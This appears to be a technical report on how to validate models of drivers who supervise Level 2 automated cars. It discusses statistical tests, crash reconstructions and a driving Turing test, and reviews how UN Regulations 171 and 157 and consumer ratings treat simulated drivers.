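A test of a single mechanism can be simple. Across published takeover experiments, each extra second of available time adds about 0.3 seconds to the average takeover time. In the worked accumulation model it adds 0.39 seconds, so the effect is in the right direction but too large. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.36 would reduce this to 0.3 seconds, and the attentive driver would then respond to the stationary vehicle after 1.5 seconds instead of 1.97. But most of the experiments involved takeover requests, so the right value for silent failures may be different.

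### What the driver does, and how

A single error score for a whole response can hide the most important mistake. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, give the example of a simulated car that hits a vehicle in the next lane. The simulated car's path may be only slightly to one side of the path a human took, so the distance error is small even though the model has predicted a crash.

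They therefore check tactical behaviour before operational behaviour. Tactical behaviour is what the driver does, such as changing lanes or staying behind the vehicle ahead. Operational behaviour is how the driver does it, such as how small a gap the driver accepts. Comparing how smoothly the model and the human steered is not useful if the model collides where the human changed lanes.

Siebinga and colleagues tried this on a type of model that infers from recorded driving what a driver values, such as speed or distance from other cars. They used software to find 5,581 single lane changes to the left in drone footage of German motorways. Training failed for 2,302 of these. For each of the other 3,279, they ran the trained model in the same scene it was trained on and gave it the exact future path of every other vehicle.

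All the human drivers had changed lanes, but only 40.2% of the simulated drivers did, even though the researchers tested the model on its own training scenes. Another 18.1% stayed in their lane, 26.7% collided and 15.0% left the road. The simulated drivers that changed lanes did so later than people do, with less time to collision. Failing under such easy conditions is strong evidence against the model, although passing would have meant little.

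The model represented other drivers in traffic, but the same order of checks suits a model of a driver supervising automation. The tactical categories for a Level 2 driver could be leaving the automation on, braking, steering, and taking over needlessly. A model could match the average steering time of the test-track drivers who avoided the obstacle and still fail the tactical check if none of its simulated drivers watched the obstacle and did nothing.

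Choosing data is harder when validating a supervisor model. Siebinga and colleagues prefer recordings made without drivers' knowledge, since people may drive differently when they know they are being watched. But drone footage doesn't show whether the automation is on or where the driver is looking. Researchers therefore have to put instruments in the car, and the driver will usually know about them.

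### Why averages mislead

In the example of the stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead, the driver must start braking within 3.125 seconds. Suppose two response-time models both have a mean of 1.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, but one uses a normal distribution, which is symmetrical, and the other a lognormal one.

| | Normal | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.50 s | 1.50 s |
| Standard deviation | 0.50 s | 0.50 s |
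| Median | 1.50 s | 1.42 s |
| Drivers who brake too late | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Chance that none of 60 participants brakes too late | 97% | 63% |

The lognormal model predicts about 13 times as many crashes, but a paper that reported only the mean and standard deviation would give the same figures for both models. An experiment with 60 people would probably not show which model is right, because the most likely result under either is that nobody brakes too late. If the lognormal model is correct, researchers would need about 1,300 participants to observe ten who brake too late.

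Making the test harder does not necessarily help to distinguish the models. A deadline of 2 seconds produces plenty of failures to count, but the two models predict nearly the same rate. The normal model has 15.9% of drivers braking too late and the lognormal model 14.7%, which reverses their earlier order. The difference that matters for safety is among the slowest drivers, and only data on slow drivers can show which model describes them better. The shape of the whole curve helps somewhat. For instance, the normal model has about one driver in 740 responding before the hazard appears, which is a good reason to reject it without any experiment.

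### How similar is similar enough?

Wu, Sander and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical Equivalence Testing and Its Application in Synthetic Pre-Crash Scenario Validation* that failing to detect a difference between two things does not establish that they are equivalent. Yet researchers sometimes call a driver model realistic because a significance test found no difference between the model and the data.

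Suppose a model's average response time is 0.05 seconds longer than that of a group of real drivers, whose times have a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. With 20 drivers, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from −0.17 to 0.27 seconds. The difference is not statistically significant, yet the model could be wrong by a quarter of a second. With 500 drivers, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.09 seconds. The difference is now significant, but it is acceptable to an engineer who can tolerate an error of 0.1 seconds.

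Wu and colleagues propose that researchers set limits on the tolerable difference before they see the results, estimate the range that contains the true difference with 95% probability, and accept the model only if the whole range lies within the limits. The measures should suit the system under test. For rear-end crashes, Wu and colleagues chose how hard each driver braked, the change in the struck vehicle's speed during the crash (delta-v), and the last moment when full braking could have prevented the crash.

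The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic compares whole distributions by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative curves, but it can miss important differences in rare events. For the normal and lognormal models above, the largest gap is 6.5 percentage points, at around 1.5 seconds, while the gap at the deadline is only 0.7 points. An engineer who allowed a gap of 10 points would treat the two models as equivalent. A model for safety work therefore needs a separate limit on the share of drivers who miss the deadline.

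### Comparing simulated crashes with real ones

Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation*, tested a driver model on the severity of the crashes it produced. They started from 103 rear-end crashes in manual driving from GIDAS, a German database of injury crashes. For each crash, they kept the movement of the vehicle in front, removed the following driver's braking, and put a simulated driver in the following car.

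The simulated driver can crash by looking away at the wrong moment, following too closely, braking too gently or not reacting at all. The researchers took glance durations and braking strengths from the SHRP2 recordings. If the time to collision is already below 5 seconds when the driver looks back at the road, the driver starts braking half a second after looking back. The researchers combined 67 glance durations with six braking strengths to create 402 versions of each crash. They then added crashes in which a sleepy driver never brakes, so that these made up 10% of all crashes.

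At first the simulated crashes looked too mild, with an average delta-v of 13.63 km/h against 17.84 km/h in the real ones. But about 70% of rear-end crashes injure nobody, and GIDAS leaves those out. The researchers therefore estimated the chance that a crash of a given severity would get into the database:

chance of inclusion = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(4.15 − 0.388 × delta-v))

This formula gives a simulated crash a weight of 0.10 at a delta-v of 5 km/h and 0.97 at 20 km/h. The table shows the corrected results. In the alternative model, the driver brakes a random time after the brake lights ahead come on.

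| | Average delta-v | Estimated risk of serious injury, relative to the real crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Real crashes | 17.84 km/h | – |
| Model with glances and the other three causes | 17.50 km/h | 6% too high |
| Model that reacts to brake lights | 22.55 km/h | 119% too high |

The brake-light model could not handle 35 of the 103 crashes because the vehicle in front was not braking or was already stationary. A Level 2 driver facing a stationary vehicle is in the same situation.

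An average can also be right because errors cancel out, so Bärgman and colleagues ranked the delta-v of each original crash among those of all the crashes the model had generated from the same situation. If the model is right, a real crash is equally likely to fall anywhere in its ranking, and about a tenth of the 103 real crashes should fall in each tenth. Too many fell in the upper part, so the model tended to produce milder crashes than the real ones, even though the averages matched closely. Some of the mismatch may come from GIDAS, which would have left out the same situations if they had ended mildly.

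This is one of the more thorough validations of a driver model, but the GIDAS crashes were not a fully independent test, because they also supplied the movement of the vehicle in front and helped to set the inclusion formula. The researchers had also begun with glances from a study of 20 Volvo employees, in which nobody looked away for longer than 2.6 seconds. Once they saw that long glances mattered, they switched to SHRP2, where the longest glance was 6.7 seconds, and the fit improved. The switch was sensible, but a test independent of that choice would need new crashes.

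Crash severity is also a poor guide to crash frequency. When the researchers raised the looming threshold by 50%, average delta-v changed by only 0.49 km/h, which they took as a sign that the model is robust. However, the number of simulated crashes rose by 26%, which matters more for estimating how many crashes a warning prevents.

Bärgman and colleagues also simulated an ideal driver monitor. It would prevent 37% of the crashes if it removed every glance away from the road longer than 3 seconds, and 51% if the limit were 2 seconds. The comparison with GIDAS supports the simulation of crashes without a monitor, but not these two percentages, which were calculated by assuming that every driver obeys the monitor.

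McDonald and colleagues attribute the 3.5% error in predicting crashes to Rösener, Hiller and colleagues (2017), in *How Safe is Automated Driving?*. The figure is second-hand, and we can't tell from it alone which crashes the researchers counted or whether they had used the same crashes to build the model. It also seems to concern drivers in control of their own cars. Roesener, Eckstein and Zlocki, in *Prospective Effectiveness Assessment of Road Vehicle Automation Based on Driver Performance Models*, use such models as a baseline for judging automation, not to represent a driver supervising it.

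A model can predict the total number of crashes accurately but get the mix of crashes wrong. Suppose 200 real crashes involve 100 distracted drivers and 100 attentive ones, and a model predicts 160 distracted and 47 attentive. Its total of 207 is only 3.5% too high, but the model would greatly exaggerate the benefit of a gaze warning.

### New drivers, new situations and new interfaces

A model should predict data that its makers did not use to calibrate it, and how they divide the data determines what the test can show. Suppose 40 people each make ten takeovers. If the engineer picks 300 of the 400 takeovers at random for calibration, nearly everyone also appears among the other 100, so the model can do well by fitting the habits of these 40 people. Leaving ten people out of the calibration and testing the model on them shows whether it works for new drivers. Copies of the same event must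 not appear in both the calibration and test data, though they probably did for the brake-or-steer predictions from Safe-D.

A new situation is a harder test because the model's mechanism must be right, not just its parameters. For example, Markkula's early looming model braked prematurely behind stationary vehicles, and further tests with slowing vehicles would not have exposed this flaw.

For work on interfaces, the most relevant test of a driver model is whether it predicts how drivers behave with a new interface. An engineer who has calibrated a model on drivers with a 5-second gaze warning should record its predictions for a 3-second warning before running the experiment. If the predictions fail, the engineer can recalibrate the model on the 3-second data, but those data can then no longer validate it, so the next test needs another interface.

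i4Driving planned its track experiments in two rounds. According to TUM's *i4Driving*, researchers gathered data for building the model, then tested again afterwards for calibration and validation. CORDIS describes the later round as a comparison of the model's predictions with measured driving. Only the drives that researchers keep out of the calibration count as validation.

### Limits of the data

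**Simulators.** *Using Driver Control Models to Understand and Evaluate Behavioral Validity* (Markkula, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes three tests of how far a simulator changes people's driving. Counting the cones that drivers knock over shows whether they perform the task as well as on the road, and tracking the car's path shows whether it moves in the same way. A driver model is needed to test whether drivers respond to the same situation with the same control movements, because a driver may have to work the wheel harder in the simulator to follow the same path.

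In one experiment, eight professional test drivers did a slalom and a lane change on snow and ice in northern Sweden, then repeated both tasks in a simulator at Leeds. In some simulator runs, the researchers switched off the motion or the force feedback in the steering wheel. They fitted steering models to the driving, and some of the fitted parameters shifted in similar ways in both tasks when the feedback was missing. Such a shift shows how the simulator has changed the driver's steering.

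Markkula and colleagues note that their reasoning also applies to drivers who monitor a partially automated car. An engineer could stage the same silent failure on a track and in a simulator, fit the same accumulation model to both sets of data, and check whether drivers give looming the same weight in each. If they do not, the engineer should use the weight from the track. A simulator may well change drivers' trust in the car more than anything else, and a test of eight experts steering on ice cannot measure that trust in ordinary drivers.

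Crashes are rare, so data on them are scarce, but researchers can combine sources to get more. In *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*, Wu, Flannagan and colleagues built a synthetic set of rear-end crashes, from slight contact to severe impact, and checked its distributions against the combined data it came from. They suggest using the set as a benchmark for other methods. The set is useful for this, but an engineer who compares a driver model with synthetic crashes is comparing one model with another, and both may contain the same error.

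Near-crashes are far more common than crashes, but they include only events in which somebody reacted in time. *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment* (Olleja, 2024) reports that crashes generated from near-crashes and everyday driving were very different from real crashes, and less severe. The engineer can correct for this by selecting simulated events in the same way as the real ones. If researchers found their near-crashes by searching for hard braking, the engineer should compare them only with simulated events that also contain hard braking and end without a crash.

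Different explanations can fit the same data equally well. The driver who expects the car to brake, and so discounts half of the looming, starts braking for the stationary vehicle after 3.16 seconds. So does a driver who uses all of the looming but is slow to act, braking only when the total reaches 1 instead of 0.5. At every other speed and distance, the two drivers would also start braking at the same moment, so more data of this kind could never show which explanation is right.

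Now suppose a warning tone sounds after 1 second and adds 0.25 to each driver's total. The driver who expects the car to brake now responds after 1.97 seconds, and the driver who is slow to act responds after 2.64 seconds. Two models that make identical predictions without a warning therefore predict different benefits from the tone. Distinguishing them requires running the experiment with the tone, which is another reason to test a model on a new interface.

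### Uncertainty in i4Driving

Testing cannot remove all these doubts, and i4Driving takes them into account in its method. According to CORDIS, one of the project's aims is to "validate, or better corroborate" driver models. A corroborated model has passed the tests so far. *i4Driving project*, from CCAM Partnership, the European partnership on automated mobility, describes a cycle of targeted experiments and refinement, supported by calibration, Monte Carlo simulation and global sensitivity analysis.

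A Monte Carlo simulation runs the model many times, drawing the uncertain values at random each time, and produces a range of outcomes instead of a single number. A global sensitivity analysis then calculates how much of that range comes from each uncertain value. It varies all the values together because their effects do not simply add up. The table illustrates this with the lognormal model of response times and the deadline of 3.125 seconds.

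| Mean response time | Standard deviation | Drivers who brake too late |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.8% |
| 1.8 s | 0.5 s | 1.5% |
| 1.5 s | 0.7 s | 3.0% |
| 1.8 s | 0.7 s | 4.9% |

An engineer who changed one value at a time would find increases of 0.8 and 2.3 percentage points and would expect about 3.8% of drivers to be late if both changed, but the model gives 4.9%. The analysis also shows that, in this case, money would be better spent on measuring the spread of response times more precisely than on doing the same for the average.

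The project also aims for what CORDIS calls a "Modelling of the Modelling Process", which extends the analysis to the modellers' own choices, such as the shape of the distribution. Varying only the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution would not reveal that a lognormal one gives 13 times as many late drivers.

For the same reason, the project favours benchmarks based on the distribution of outcomes, such as the median and an upper percentile. The CCAM Partnership presents these as methods but gives no figure for how accurately the project's model predicts crashes.

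### Can people tell the model from a human?

i4Driving also asked people whether its model seems human, in a variation on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. In 2023 the researchers planned to have people ride in a car driven by the model and also meet it in traffic, as Sievers (2023), in *Better traffic simulation will improve safety assessment of self-driving vehicles*, reported.

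*Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol* (Tang, Zillmann and colleagues, February 2026) reports results from the traffic version. Thirty participants drove in a simulator alongside a pink car. Sometimes the i4Driving model controlled the pink car, and sometimes a person in another room did. The pink car joined the motorway in front of the participant, overtook a lorry, or swapped lanes with the participant before a fork. Participants said aloud what they thought of the pink car and then rated its realism from 1 to 7.

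Participants rated the model as clearly less realistic and less predictable than the human. To turn the ratings into a Turing test, the researchers counted 1 to 3 as a guess of "model" and 5 to 7 as a guess of "human", and dropped the 4s. Participants were then right 67.3% of the time. Tang and colleagues conclude that participants could not reliably tell the two apart. This is fair in that a third of the guesses were wrong, but participants still did better than the 50% expected from random guessing, so the model did not pass for human.

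The published breakdown of these guesses seems to contain a mistake, because it assigns 108 ratings to the human driver, although 30 participants can have given at most 90. The numbers make sense if the rows and columns were swapped. If so, participants found the human realistic in 68 of 79 ratings and the model in 40 of 77, which also fits the average scores better.

The test is also unusual because the researchers had told participants that a computer controlled every pink car. Participants were therefore judging how realistic the driving looked, not whether a computer was driving.

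Their comments were more useful than the score. Fifteen people noticed that the model failed to merge and either drove on along the hard shoulder or vanished. The model looks for a gap behind the car in front and ignores vehicles coming from behind, so the developers know what to fix. Other complaints had nothing to do with the model. In the lorry scenario, 26 people remarked on the fierce acceleration, which the researchers had imposed so that the vehicle would reach the lorry in time.

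A driver model can look human and still have the wrong crash risk. Each participant met the model nine times. If 0.77% of its responses were dangerously late, a participant would have a 93% chance of seeing none of them. At a rate of 0.06%, the chance would be over 99%. Participants could not reliably tell these two models apart by watching, though one would crash 13 times as often. A model may also look odd for harmless reasons, such as never using its indicators.

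The problem is worse for a driver supervising automation, who does very little for most of a journey. A simulated Level 2 driver that sat still and never intervened would look human until the automation first failed without warning.

### Validating a model for two warning designs

Suppose a manufacturer wants a driver model to help it choose between a gaze warning after 3 seconds and one after 5 seconds, in a Level 2 car. A reasonable sequence would be:

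1. **State the use and the limits.** The model has to predict which warning prevents more rear-end crashes once drivers have got used to it. Before collecting any data, the engineers decide how large an error they can accept, for example 5 percentage points in the share of drivers who look up within a second of the tone. A regulator may have requirements of its own.
2. **Verify the program.** A script turns the simulated driver's eyes away for a set time, and the engineers check that the tone sounds when it should. They also compare a few braking cases with calculations by hand.
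3. **Calibrate on one group of drivers.** These people drive without a gaze warning and then with the 5-second one.
4. **Predict a second group.** The engineers leave the parameters alone and compare the model with new drivers who have the same warning. They look mainly at the longest glances and the slowest responses.
5. **Predict the other warning.** They write down what the model expects from the 3-second tone and then try it on a third group. The most important number is the difference between the two warnings, since an error that affects both equally would not change the choice.
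6. **Stage a silent failure.** Some drivers in each group meet a hazard that the car ignores, because drivers who look up at the tone may still wait for the car to brake. A test track is better than a simulator for this, if the engineers can make it safe.
7. **Measure habituation.** The choice in the worked comparison depended on whether each tone makes drivers 1% or 2% less likely to respond to the next. After 36 tones, 70% of drivers would still respond in the first case and 48% in the second, a difference that a few dozen drivers would usually reveal. At seven tones an hour, this takes about five hours of driving with the automation on, spread over several days or weeks.
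8. **Compare simulated crashes with real ones.** The engineers run the model without a gaze warning on reconstructed crashes, correct for the way the database selects them, and check each crash as well as the average. Crashes from manual driving can test whether late braking leads to the right impact speeds, but not how often a supervising driver looks away.
9. **Vary everything that is still uncertain.** The computer draws all the doubtful values together, several thousand times, and records which warning prevents more crashes in each draw. If the 3-second warning wins in 97% of them, the manufacturer can choose it with some confidence. If it wins in 60%, the model has not settled the question, and the sensitivity analysis shows which value to measure next.

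## What do regulators and safety assessors accept?

Under UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, a national type approval authority, such as RDW in the Netherlands, decides whether the manufacturer's evidence shows that the car is safe. The authority may accept simulations as part of that evidence, but the regulation contains little guidance on how to judge a simulated driver.

### The approval route in Regulation 171

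UNECE combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents, physical tests, and monitoring of the cars after sale. Virtual tests are optional.

For the audit, the manufacturer explains how the system works, what happens when a part fails, and what could go wrong even when every part works, such as the car misreading the road. Its analysis has to include reasonably foreseeable driver misuse. The authority checks that the reasoning is logical and that the manufacturer has carried out its validation plan. It also simulates the failure of at least one component, tests the interface and the driver monitoring, and checks situations where the driver has to cope with the system's limits, such as an object that is hard to detect.

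The system must be free of "unreasonable risk", which UNECE defines as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The overall risk of a Level 2 car depends on how well drivers supervise it, so applying this definition literally requires an estimate of driver behaviour.

The track tests confirm that the car responds as the manufacturer has declared. In one, the car is travelling at 120 km/h when a vehicle doing 70 km/h moves into its lane, about 21 metres ahead. Others use dummy pedestrians and cyclists, or have the car turn across oncoming traffic. The authority then chooses a route on public roads that should bring the system close to its limits. These drives do not have to include safety-critical situations or failures, so they give little information about the moments when supervision matters most.

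After sale, the manufacturer must notify the authority of any crash it learns of in which an injury required medical assistance or an airbag deployed, if the system was on at the time or within the 5 seconds before. At least once a year, it must also report the distance driven, how often cars responded to an unavailable driver, and how often the system switched itself off. These figures could help test a driver model. For example, a model that predicts ten times as many automatic stops as the cars record is wrong about how drivers respond to warnings. But manufacturers don't have to report takeovers by the driver, so the report may omit a silent failure that the driver caught in time.

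Manufacturers may add virtual tests, particularly for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or road. If they do, they must give the authority a credibility assessment, as described in Annex 5 of the regulation.

### What makes a simulation credible under Annex 5

Most of Annex 5 consists of recommendations, and few of them are specific to cars. The recommendations largely overlap with the scientific methods for validating a driver model, with more emphasis on record-keeping.

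The manufacturer should describe all the simulation tools it uses, the purpose of the tests and the assumptions behind them, and justify the difference it tolerates between simulation and reality. How closely the authority examines a model depends on how much the model influences the system and how serious an error would be. A driver model used to justify a warning strategy would probably rank high on both.

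The manufacturer should record where its data came from, show that the data cover the simulated functions, and document the calibration. A supervisor model calibrated only on manual driving or Level 3 takeovers would be hard to defend by these criteria. If a model contains random elements, the manufacturer should describe how much its results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly. For a driver model that draws glance durations at random, this means storing the random seed, so that an assessor can replay a rare drive in which the driver looked away for too long.

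**Verification** covers coding errors and numerical errors, such as the half-second update interval that delayed braking in the worked accumulation model. It also includes a sensitivity analysis.

To validate a simulation, the manufacturer compares simulated and physical tests on measures such as speed over time, time to collision and the start of braking. UNECE's examples of what to validate are the environment (roads, weather and the interaction of road users), the sensors, the vehicle's steering, brakes and powertrain, and combinations of these. The examples do not include the driver who supervises the car.

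The manufacturer should estimate the **uncertainty** in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, calculate its effect on the results, and add a safety margin. Suppose the manufacturer allows at most 3% of drivers to brake too late. In the earlier example of uncertain response times, the model predicted 0.8% with the original values but 4.9% with the least favourable ones, which is over the limit. The manufacturer would then have to narrow the range by measuring response times better, or change the car.

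UNECE suggests gauging structural uncertainty by comparing different modelling approaches. This comparison is particularly important for driver models, as Bärgman and colleagues showed in their simulations of collision warnings.

Annex 5 defines "driver-in-the-loop" testing as a way to test how people and automation interact, using a real driver, typically in a driving simulator. UNECE's original annex does not discuss computer models of the supervising driver.

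UNECE does not ban simulated supervisors. It presents the subsystems as examples and recommends validating every relevant model in the toolchain. A manufacturer that adds a simulated supervisor should therefore validate it like the other models, but has to work out for itself which human data would be convincing and how large an error is acceptable.

There is no sign that later versions fill the gap. The version in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), published in September 2025, still has an Annex 5 with the same title. The latest changes that GlobalAutoRegs lists for the 02 series of amendments affect Annexes 1, 3 and 4 but not Annex 5.

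The authority would also find it harder to have tests involving drivers repeated. If virtual and physical results disagree, the assessor may ask the manufacturer to repeat the tests. This is routine for a braking test, but an experiment that exposes 60 people to a staged silent failure would take as much work to repeat as a research project.

### Controllability

UNECE requires the system to remain controllable, taking into account the driver's potential reaction time "as relevant to the situation". The regulation defines controllability as a measure of the probability of avoiding harm once a hazardous condition occurs, but the requirement itself doesn't specify a reaction time or a minimum probability. The manufacturer describes how it keeps the system controllable, which may include monitoring the driver or limiting how strongly the system can steer, and the authority assesses this approach.

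A driver model can supply the missing probability. Suppose a fault makes a 1.8-metre-wide car veer from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane towards the next one. The side of the car starts 0.85 metres from the line. At a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the most that UNECE lets a manufacturer specify for lane keeping in a passenger car, it reaches the line in 0.75 seconds. If the manufacturer limits the acceleration to 1 m/s², it takes 1.3 seconds.

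The table shows how many drivers would start to correct the steering in time. The response times are invented. They follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 second with hands on the wheel and 1.5 seconds with hands off. The standard deviation of their logarithm is 0.4 in both cases.

| Sideways acceleration | Time to reach the line | Hands on | Hands off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 0.75 s | 24% | 4% |
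| 1 m/s² | 1.3 s | 75% | 36% |

With these numbers, weaker steering helps more than keeping hands on the wheel, and doing both helps most. An expert on a test track can show that a correction is physically possible, but not how many ordinary drivers would manage it. The result depends heavily on the response times, though. A manufacturer that measured them on alert participants who expected trouble would get an overly favorable result, and the requirement's wording does not rule this out.

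The requirement fits unwanted steering better than a failure to brake, where the error is that the car does nothing. UNECE covers failures to brake through the authority's check on objects that are hard to detect and the manufacturer's duty to justify limits that the system cannot sense. A manufacturer could use a driver model in that justification, but the model would need to include drivers who watch the road and wait for the car to act.

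### The benchmark drivers in Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping at Level 3, uses models of human drivers only as benchmarks. The system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver could, and two models help determine which crashes such a driver could prevent. They apply when another vehicle cuts in, when the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one, and when the vehicle ahead brakes. Both models simulate braking but not steering.

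Olleja and colleagues describe how the models handle a cut-in. The competent and careful driver model, which comes from Japan's car manufacturers, works in steps:

1. The other vehicle moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to get ready to brake.
3. The driver then brakes, but only once the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
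4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s².

The regulation gives no source or reason for these values. The other model, the fuzzy safety model, predicts the paths of both vehicles and grades the danger instead of applying fixed thresholds. It calculates two scores between 0 and 1. As the score for careful driving rises, braking increases gradually to 4 m/s². Once the score for an imminent crash is above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s².

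Olleja and colleagues ran both models on the 38 American near-crashes from which they had removed the real drivers' braking.

| | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy safety model | Real drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical start of braking, compared with the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier | – |
| Braked while the other vehicle was still entirely in its own lane | 35% | 71% | 63% |
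| Crashes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The competent and careful driver model braked in only 34 of the events, though the four in which it did nothing ended without a crash. All three of its crashes involved vehicles that moved sideways quickly, because its delay is fixed and, unlike a real driver's, does not shorten when the situation is urgent. In the lane from the previous example, a vehicle drifting over at 0.5 m/s is 0.1 metres across the line when the simulated driver is ready to brake, while one moving at 1.5 m/s is 1.25 metres across.

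The fuzzy safety model, by contrast, reacts too readily. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the real driver did, and in one it reacted to a vehicle that was still two lanes away. In an earlier test on recordings of ordinary German motorway traffic, Mattas and colleagues also found that it often reacted to vehicles that never left their lane.

A benchmark driver model that reacts too slowly lets an unsafe system pass. One that brakes too readily may avoid a crash that no sensible human could have prevented, and the regulator would then hold the automation to a needlessly strict standard.

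The sample was small, covered only cut-ins, and left out events in which the driver had steered. 66% of the drivers were under 35. Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were probably average or worse, which makes it a more serious flaw that a model of a careful driver braked later than they did. The researchers conclude that both models need substantial improvement.

### Why passing a benchmark is not enough at Level 2

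Even a perfect benchmark would test only the car's driving, whereas Olleja's thesis proposes evaluating an assistance system by the combined performance of system and driver.

Suppose one Level 2 car handles 99% of hazards by itself, and its drivers handle 90% of the rest. It crashes in 1 of every 1,000 hazards. A second car handles 99.5% by itself, but its drivers trust it more and handle only 70% of the rest, so it crashes in 1.5 of every 1,000. These numbers are invented, but a car could do better against a benchmark in this way and still be more dangerous on the road.

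The comparison also doesn't simulate the interface's display, warnings or driver monitor, so a manufacturer could remove all three from a Level 2 car without changing its score.

### The dispute over the 2026 amendments

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations adopted the 02 series of amendments to Regulation 171 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*). The series lets a Level 2 car start manoeuvres such as overtaking by itself. Adopted amendments enter into force unless a blocking minority objects within six months (European Commission, 2025), so the series should take effect around the start of 2027. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a late change that sets 1 September 2029 as a date for no longer accepting certain type approvals, presumably those under older versions.

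The rules have changed quickly. In the original regulation, the section on system-initiated manoeuvres was blank. A supplement proposed in 2025 deleted references to these manoeuvres because nobody had yet proposed allowing them and the references could be misleading. The supplement passed by 41 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The separate changes to the 01 series would also allow hands-off driving on "highway-like" roads. GlobalAutoRegs summarises these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between directions, and no level crossings or junctions. The original regulation's definition of a highway also requires a ban on pedestrians and cyclists, but the summary does not mention one. If cyclists may use such roads, an engineer simulating hands-off driving there should include them among the hazards that the car might miss. France's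 expert noted that the concept was meant only for the 02 series, and China's expert said it was incompatible with Chinese road classes.

Norway and ETSC object to the direction of the rules. Norway welcomed the stricter driver monitoring in the 02 series but warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres may bring assistance too close to full automation. ETSC argues that people watch less carefully as systems improve, that a driver who looks at the road may be thinking about something else, and that the driver is still legally responsible. It also complains that the EU has no central agency to investigate crashes involving these systems, whereas American manufacturers must report such crashes to the federal road safety agency.

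In January, China asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before extending the rules. In the answer reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the chair of the task force that drafted the amendments said that each new series adds uses and is not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the previous one. This explains why the amendments came so fast, but it is not evidence of safety. The chair of the working party added that every regulation is expected to improve safety, and invited delegations to send data.

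The amendments have a stronger defence than this reply. UNECE's original reasons for the regulation were that assistance reduces the driver's workload and that features already reaching the market needed common rules. The 02 series also combines the new freedoms with stronger monitoring, and GlobalAutoRegs lists controllability requirements for complex situations among the series' contents. Bärgman and Victor's simulations of longer glances are also reassuring, although they did not cover hands-off driving or manoeuvres started by the car.

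The experiments on supervision support part of ETSC's argument. The test-track crashes confirm that visual engagement is a weak safeguard, but the evidence against letting go of the wheel is less clear. Less is known about system-initiated manoeuvres. A driver who did not ask for a lane change has to work out what the car is doing before judging whether the manoeuvre is safe, and the experiments on silent failures did not test this.

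The Council of the EU sets the EU's common position for these votes before each meeting. EU member states also decide on individual products. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote on Tesla Assisted Driving.

On 24 June, the World Forum adopted separate rules for cars that need no supervision, and the rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

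### Predictions of safety benefit

Governments and insurers also want to know how many crashes a system would prevent. The ISO 21934 series describes how to predict this by simulation for technology that acts before a crash. Its first part, published in 2021, explains how to compare simulations run without the technology (the baseline) and with it (the treatment), and treats driver behaviour as something an assessor may have to model. It is a technical report and contains no requirements, so an assessor can follow it and still choose a driver model that favours the product.

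The V4SAFETY project aimed to make such predictions comparable and state their uncertainty. For a Level 2 warning, a sensible minimum would be to repeat the prediction with several driver models built on different ideas and publish all the results.

### Consumer ratings

Consumer organisations use physical tests to rate driver engagement. When IIHS first rated partial automation safeguards in March 2024, its testers looked away from the road, took their hands off the wheel and covered the driver-monitoring camera, then recorded how the car responded. IIHS rated 11 of the 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

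Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, began grading motorway assistance systems in 2020. It scores how well the car assists and how well it keeps the driver engaged, and a car must do well on both to get a high grade. The assessors examine the manufacturer's marketing, the display and the driver monitoring, and measure how easily a driver can steer against the system.

Neither of these procedures includes a driver model. The tester follows a script, which shows whether the car gives a warning but not whether its owner would respond. IIHS still makes an assumption about behaviour when it sets deadlines for reminders, namely that drivers benefit from earlier ones. In the worked comparison of gaze warnings, this was true only if drivers were slow to start ignoring them.
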